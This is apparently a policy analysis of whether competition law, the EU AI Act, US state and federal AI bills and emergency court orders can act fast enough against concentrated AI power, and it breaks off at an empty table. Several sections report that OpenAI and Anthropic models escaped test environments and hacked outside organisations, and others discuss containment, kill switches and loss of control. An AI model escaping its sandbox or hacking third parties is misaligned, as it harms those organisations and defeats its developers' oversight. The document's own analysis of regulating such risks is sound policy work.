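F / q + c

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, and the market has 100 million users who each cost $10 a year to serve. One company can supply everyone for $20 per user. Two companies that each train a model and split the users equally would need $30 per user, or 50 per cent more. If each user costs $100 to serve, the figures are $110 and $120, so a second company raises the cost per user by only 9 per cent. The market can then support several competitors without much waste.

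OpenAI's evidence in the Italian case suggests that AI is closer to the second example. The company told the authority that each additional user is expensive to serve, unlike with search engines and social networks. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but AI models do need expensive chips every time they answer a question. But if training costs keep growing much faster than revenue, fixed costs will dominate again. A company that can run its models at a larger scale than anyone else could still gain an advantage unrelated to cost per user.

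Competition among models also looks strong for now. Open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by only a few months, which is hard to reconcile with a settled monopoly over models. The argument for lasting market power is stronger for the specialised computing power that AI needs, where the CMA provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had strong positions as suppliers. It is also stronger for the apps through which people reach AI, as the WhatsApp case illustrates. People use WhatsApp because everyone else does, and Meta tried to extend the power this gave it to a market where its own assistant faced plenty of competition.

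Whether AI is a natural monopoly affects which legal check makes sense. If it is, breaking up the leader would raise costs, and one company would probably come to dominate again. Utility-style regulation would suit it better, but that requires a statute, which takes several years to prepare. If AI is not a natural monopoly, antitrust authorities can focus on keeping access to users, chips and cloud services open, and interim orders could achieve much of that within months.

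Neither view describes a market in which AI does most of the research. A company could have a modest market share and half a dozen comparable rivals until its systems began to improve themselves faster than anyone else's. An authority that looked at the market before then would find no dominant company and little to act on. By the time the company's share made it look dominant, it might already be years ahead. Authorities would need a trigger other than market share, such as the computing power or the abilities of a company's models, and competition law does not have one.

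## The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

Unlike competition law, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers that train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and could enforce those duties from August 2026, more than five years later. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, so legislators had to rewrite the bill to fit the changed technology.

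### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle a position on the draft and then negotiate a common text. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives dates for most of these steps, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* lists Parliament's amendments. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows when each part begins to apply.

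| Date | Stage | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | 1 year 7 months |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its amendments | 2 years 1 month |
| 9 December 2023 | Political agreement | 2 years 7 months |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | 3 years 9 months |
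| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 7 years 3 months |

The EU AI Act took about as long to go from proposal to enforcement as the Google search case took to go from complaint to final judgment. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of the strongest models, with a time horizon of about three and a half minutes by METR's revised estimate. Three months after enforcement began, the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours, though on a harder set of tasks.

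The last year before enforcement was a deliberate grace period. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not yet punish them if they didn't. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, spent the year collecting information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office still prefers to start with these talks and uses its legal powers when they are not enough.

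### How ChatGPT changed the bill

The 2021 proposal set rules for AI systems based on their purpose. A system that screened job applicants counted as high-risk and faced strict requirements, while a spam filter faced almost none. A model that can screen applicants, write code and chat about medicine does not fit that scheme, because its developer cannot list all its uses in advance.

National governments were already addressing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its position six days later, but the text was dated 25 November and contained a new title on general-purpose AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. ChatGPT made the issue urgent, and, according to CICeRO's *AI Act*, Parliament's amendments of June 2023 changed the bill significantly in response to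 the spread of generative AI and the large models behind it.

France, Germany and Italy then pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The news agency Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the matter in the first 22 hours of the final talks in December 2023, and that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

The duties began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could enforce them after three years and eight months, even though a suitable bill was already halfway through the legislature when ChatGPT came out. But the slowness also helped. If the Act had passed in 2022, it would have done little to regulate chatbots, and legislators would have had to start again with an amendment. Legislators could use the delay to widen their bill, whereas in the Google and Meta cases new technology weakened the government's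 position as time passed.

Under the final text, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that escapes human control, violations of basic rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, nuclear or radioactive material. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, when most of them will be obsolete.

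### Does the computing threshold still work?

Under Article 51 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to the most advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but not the model's abilities. It must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. This helps legal oversight because the notice can arrive before the model has done anything, much as merger notification removes the delay in detecting acquisitions.

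The threshold's weakness is that the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. If better algorithms cut it by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with one twenty-seventh as many, or about 4 × 10^23, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, companies keep spending more on training, so more models cross the threshold, which only a few could reach in 2023.

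Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The threshold probably still covers the strongest models, but it no longer separates them from many ordinary ones. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is at most ten times the EU threshold. If algorithms keep improving quickly, a developer might eventually build a leading model that falls below it.

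Covering too many models is a problem because the AI Office is small. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in spring 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission announced another 38 posts that July. An office this small would do better to examine five models closely than fifty superficially.

Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, so the Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which it adopts alone. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The procedure could therefore take well under a year, while the Act itself took more than three.

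The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the threshold for "systemic" AI models. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments that September on changing the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update. The delay came from disagreement about the right threshold, which a faster procedure would not have resolved. Developers can also fairly object to frequent changes, since they need to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend hundreds of millions on it.

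The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the most advanced group, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This is probably the better safeguard, because officials can look at what the model can do. But the panel is new. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

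### The code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties. Experts can revise a code far more quickly than Parliament and the Council can revise a law. The first code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July (IDPC, *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*), three weeks before the duties applied. The Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed it.

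Codes are the part of the system that can best keep up with AI, but they are also the part that binds companies least. Signing the code does not create a presumption that a developer has complied with the Act. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and make it valid across the EU. The regulation that made this change, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes codes as having "limited legal effect."

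### Postponing the high-risk rules

The same regulation delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been the core of the 2021 proposal. These rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later. Those for AI inside products moved by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

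Legislators delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have had to follow rules whose details were unfinished. The delay also widens an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin generally do not have to meet them until their makers significantly change the design, so systems launched before December 2027 can benefit.

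Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who think it demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay.

The AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, shows that the EU can legislate quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and it took effect less than seven months later, on 2 December. It helped that legislators only had to add to the Act's existing list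 of prohibited practices, and that hardly anyone wanted to defend this one. A rule that cost the leading AI companies a great deal of money would be controversial, and legislators probably couldn't just add it to an existing list.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, less than a third of the maximum in EU competition cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as escalating, starting with requests for documents.

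The European Commission set out the procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted two weeks before enforcement began. Officials can ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the computers it runs on, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging so that it cannot monitor their tests. The Commission can compel a company to open its systems, whereas METR had to negotiate its access to Anthropic and accept redactions.

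The regulation also lets the Commission issue interim orders, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It can do so on an initial finding that a developer has broken the rules, even before it opens a case. The test resembles the one for the WhatsApp orders, so the Commission should be able to act within weeks or months in an emergency. In an ordinary case, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

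### The first test: agents that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. The Commission was already in talks with both companies that day, two days before it gained its enforcement powers, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

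As its first formal step, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two hacking cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

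People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So more than four months after the disclosures, the Commission had neither opened a case nor issued an interim order. If a case opened in January and took 13 months, like the first decisions under the Digital Markets Act, the decision would come in February 2028. At METR's current doubling time, the best models' time horizon would double about five times between the disclosures and that decision.

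The incidents were easy to detect because the two companies themselves reported them. The AI Office also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who might reveal an incident that a company preferred to hide.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

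The Act's text offers some support to both sides. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would mean little for development if everything before release were exempt. But the exemption is explicit, and its only exception is "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly. If a model was already on sale when the test took place, the exemption should not apply, so the dispute may depend on which version each company was testing.

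### What the Act does about concentrated power

The Act regulates the safety and transparency of AI, but not its ownership or control. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, lists aims such as a better-functioning internal market and wider use of human-centred AI. The Act does not limit a company's market share or computing power, require a leading company to share its models, or allow the Commission to break up a company. A developer could therefore comply fully while building a lead that nobody could close.

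The EU AI Act places some limits on how officials may use AI. It bans certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation, and its high-risk rules, which legislators postponed to December 2027, cover policing, border control, the courts and elections. The Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not address a seizure of power by force.

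The Act might contribute most by giving regulators information. A public authority could use notices of advanced models, incident reports and access to weights to learn that a company was pulling ahead, months before its market share showed it. It is less clear whether antitrust officials could use what the AI Office learns. When an AI system is part of a very large online platform, officials need the company's consent to use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under a similar limit in competition cases, antitrust officials would need the company's consent to use the AI Office's evidence.

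The Commission would also have trouble enforcing the Act against a model that a company never sells. Its heaviest sanction is to take a model off the EU market, which would not hurt a company that wants the model for its own research in California. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that models kept in-house are out of scope. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, partly supports her, since it treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a product on sale there. But it excepts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A system that only helps to design the next model might qualify for that exception, but might not if the next model is the product.

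The European Commission says that on 9 October 2026 it called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. The panel can raise an alert about a particular model, but the Act would have to be amended to clearly cover purely internal research.

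## American AI legislation, in Congress and the states

California took just under a year to go from introducing a bill on frontier AI, the most capable models, to enforcing its first duties. The equivalent duties in the EU took four years and three months to apply. Congress had passed no such law by 5 December 2026, although members had proposed several. Congress has passed other laws quickly. It passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and approved a $700 billion bank rescue in 2008 two weeks after the Treasury asked for one.

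### California and New York

| Stage | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Final vote | 29 August 2024 | 13 September 2025 | 12 June 2025 |
| Governor's decision | Veto, 29 September 2024 | Signature, 29 September 2025 | Signature, December 2025 |
| First binding duty | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
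| Introduction to first duty | – | Just under 12 months | About 22 months |

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and let the state's attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law based on size and cost could give a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection looks stronger now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, but the veto left California with no rule for models of any size.

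Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53 in July, so the core of the law went from draft to signature in less than three months. Counting from SB 1047, California took almost 23 months, about as long as New York.

SB 53, the law that passed, is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. It makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects whistleblowers. No state official can order a company to hold back a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also lost its strongest provision, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed the bill with that ban, but Governor Kathy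 Hochul took six months to sign it, and by then legislators had agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Under the amended law, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

SB 53 helps with detection. It requires the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But a company could report no such risk and still be widening its lead over every competitor.

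Both states could move quickly partly because one party controlled the legislature and the governor's office. Deadlines also helped in California, where the legislature had to finish by mid-September and the governor then had about a month to sign or veto bills. Most new laws there take effect on the following 1 January. If a bill fails, its sponsor finds out within the year and can try again with a different text.

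### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote on 22 May. On 1 July, about seven weeks after the ban first appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Congress came fairly close to blocking the AI laws of the country's fastest legislatures for a decade without writing any of its own. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but failed.

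President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the federal opposition to worries about overregulation and contrasts it with 2023, when OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models.

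The administration's position soon changed. A June 2026 order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Another order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September. The vice president presented them as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Presidents can issue such orders without waiting for Congress, but the next president can revoke them just as easily.

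### The bills before Congress

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which began as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and quoted a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, found that the June draft largely followed the definitions in recent state laws.

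Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft, with three sponsors from each party, and the House sent it to committee the same day. In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI models escaped during a test, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

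The Senate's own effort stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and it would have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that Congress was "in a race against the clock".

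After the elections the proposals became stronger. On 19 November three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed within two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call a remarkable shift (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

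Letting states regulate AI affects how quickly the law can change, as well as how strict it is. If Congress overrides state laws, any later correction also has to go through Congress, which has much more trouble passing AI laws than California's legislature does.

Any federal bill that Congress has not passed before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help the bills' chances there, but the bills will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

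### Who could stop a model

The proposals differ most on who can block a model, and whether anyone else has to agree first.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Commerce Secretary | After finding an imminent catastrophic risk; courts can review the order afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | In an emergency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |
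| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the government's request | Once the government has shown an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large damage |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by refusing approval | Before any release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | In an emergency, or if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |

Under the July FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers must hire licensed evaluators, who can see unredacted records at any time. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without notice if the danger is too close to allow it. A final order requires a written finding and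 lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.

The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to the federal district court in Washington. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, so defying a full 90-day order could cost $900 million for a single violation. A company close to a decisive lead might be willing to pay that, but wilful violations would also be crimes.

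This would be far quicker than any antitrust case, and it would cover internal models. But its definition of catastrophic risk fits accidents and terrorism much better than concentrated power. The model must contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, by helping someone make a weapon, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. A model that follows its owner's instructions and helps them gain control of a government may do none of these things. The Secretary also works for the president. The bill makes this order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the executive branch could restrict a model on that ground.

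The July bill may miss some of the strongest models too. Its threshold, like SB 1047's, is 10^26 operations. Officials can raise that number by rule, but the bill doesn't mention lowering it.

Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A federal judge would have the final say on halting a model, according to the newsletter BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

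Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible policies but promised to rewrite part of the draft after the backlash, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

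Requiring approval from a judge with independent tenure would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to suspend a company's model to punish its executives or help a competitor. Without that requirement, the company might lose months before a court overturned the order. But the judge would need technical evidence within days, and the evidence would probably come mainly from the company and from evaluators it pays. Letting the Secretary act first, with a court hearing soon afterwards, would be faster and would still limit abuse, as long as the hearing was not delayed.

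The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with a company that pulls ahead by automating its research. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and his co-authors think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. At METR's current doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow 32-fold in that time. The delay would give CAISI time to write standards and hire people who can apply them, but Congress could shorten it for a simple requirement, such as telling the government when AI systems take over most of a company's research.

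### What Congress did in 2001 and 2008

On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). More than four months later, neither it nor any other federal frontier AI bill had become law. Although an alarming incident can lead to a bill within days, Congress usually passes one within weeks only after something much worse.

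| Step | USA PATRIOT Act | Bank rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | Treasury sends its proposal, 20 September 2008 |
| First votes | Senate, 11 October; House, 12 October | House rejects the bill, 29 September |
| Final passage | 25 October | 3 October |
| Signature | 26 October | 3 October |
| Total | 45 days | 13 days |

The Patriot Act of 2001 and the bank rescue of 2008 both drew on earlier work. The Justice Department had asked Congress for several of the surveillance powers in the 1990s, and Treasury staff had sketched a plan to buy troubled mortgage assets in April 2008, five months before they needed it. In both years, leaders of the two parties agreed that something had to pass, and they cut short or skipped the usual committee work. Events kept up the pressure. Letters containing anthrax closed congressional offices in October 2001. The Dow Jones index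 fell 778 points the day the House voted down the bank rescue, and the House passed a longer version four days later.

Congress gave up a good deal of scrutiny to pass the Patriot Act quickly in 2001. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a compromise bill with more safeguards, but House leaders replaced it with a different text shortly before the vote on 12 October. The final version appeared on 23 October, and both houses passed it within two days, with only one senator voting against it.

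Congress set some of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which should have guaranteed a proper debate later, but in March 2006 it made most of them permanent. That same year the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance began approving the collection of nearly all Americans' phone records under section 215 of the Act, which covered business records. The public learned of this only seven years later, in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked one of the orders. Congress then took until 2015 to end the programme, far longer than it had taken to write the law.

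The Treasury's first draft of the bank rescue was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the Secretary's decisions. Congress removed that provision and added a special inspector general, an oversight panel, and a chance to refuse the last $350 billion. Even two weeks of debate improved the law, but it did little to limit how the Treasury spent the money. Members had voted for a plan to buy bad mortgage assets, but eleven days after the president signed it, the Treasury announced that it would buy $250 billion of shares in banks instead. In December it lent money to General Motors and Chrysler, a week after a separate rescue for the carmakers had died in the Senate. By the time the special inspector general took office that month, the Treasury had already committed most of the first $350 billion. The rescue probably helped stop the panic, and the government recovered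 most of the money, so the executive's freedom to change course may have been useful. The same freedom would be much more dangerous in a law that gave officials control over the most powerful AI systems.

If an AI system killed thousands of people, Congress could probably pass an emergency law within weeks. It would probably start from the FRONTIER, SAFE AI or MONITOR text because those drafts already exist, so their details matter even if none passes soon. A company that quietly gained a decisive lead would not create a similar emergency. Its share price would rise, and members of Congress would still be arguing about whether anything had gone wrong.

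### The chip-access rule of November 2026

A federal agency can move faster than Congress if an earlier statute gives it the power. Normally it must publish a proposed rule, take comments (often for 30 to 60 days), answer the important ones, and wait at least another 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The process often takes more than a year. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from these requirements, so the Commerce Department can issue an interim final rule that binds companies before the department takes comments.

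The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent time on chips abroad that they could not legally import. The House had passed a bill on such remote access in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended.

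Commerce officials answer to the president, and companies cannot point out mistakes in a rule until it binds them. A new administration can undo a rule just as fast. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued an interim final rule limiting chip exports to most of the world. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

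Export controls would also be a poor check on an American company that pulled ahead, because they govern what leaves the country and who uses it abroad. They might even widen its lead. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, so cutting them off from rented chips could weaken some of American companies' closest competitors. To restrict a model inside the United States as quickly as it can restrict exports, the Commerce Department would need new authority from Congress, such as the power to issue emergency orders in the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills.

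## Emergency court rulings, from the steel seizure to Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

When the government does something drastic on a known date, courts can move much faster than they do in antitrust cases. President Harry Truman's administration seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, 55 days later. In 1971 the government went to court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled within weeks of the first article. At METR's current doubling time, the time horizon of the best AI models would grow by about 40 per cent in 55 days. It would grow roughly a thousandfold in three years, the time the Microsoft case took to reach its appeal ruling.

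The judges in the steel case had to decide whether Congress or the Constitution had given the president the power to seize the mills. This was a question of law, so they did not need years of evidence about markets. The steel companies also knew immediately that their mills had been seized.

Lawsuits over the emergency tariffs of 2025 took longer. Judges issued their first rulings within months, but the final decision came only in 2026, and the government collected the tariffs in the meantime. Delay does less damage when the harm is a payment, because a court can order a refund. But a small importer that paid $1 million a month might go out of business after eight months, and an $8 million refund two months later would not save it. Its customers might get no refund for the higher prices they paid.

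In 2026 Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a risk to national security. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the problem of concentrated AI power, because the dispute was over who decides how the military may use a powerful model.

### The test for an injunction

A plaintiff who cannot wait for a full ruling can ask for a preliminary injunction, the main kind of interim order in American courts. The judge considers four questions:

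- Is the plaintiff likely to win the case?
- Will the plaintiff probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later payment could not put right?
- Would the order hurt the defendant more than its absence would hurt the plaintiff?
- Is the order in the public interest?

When the defendant is the government, the last two questions become one, because the government is supposed to represent the public. Appeals courts use almost the same test to decide whether to grant a stay, which puts a decision on hold while they review it.

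The test saves time because the judge only has to predict who will win. Written statements and a short hearing are usually enough for that, and the order can then protect the plaintiff for as long as the case lasts. European competition authorities issue interim orders in a similar way, as Italy's did against Meta. But an authority can act on its own initiative to protect competition in general, while an American judge needs a plaintiff who has itself been harmed or is about to be.

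### How the dispute started

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. The department held that the military, not a private company, should decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

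According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk. That label lets the department exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

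At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Two formal letters arrived on 4 March, each citing a different statute, so Anthropic had to fight one in a California trial court and the other in the D.C. Circuit in Washington.

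The dates in this table come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's pages on the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, and the Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
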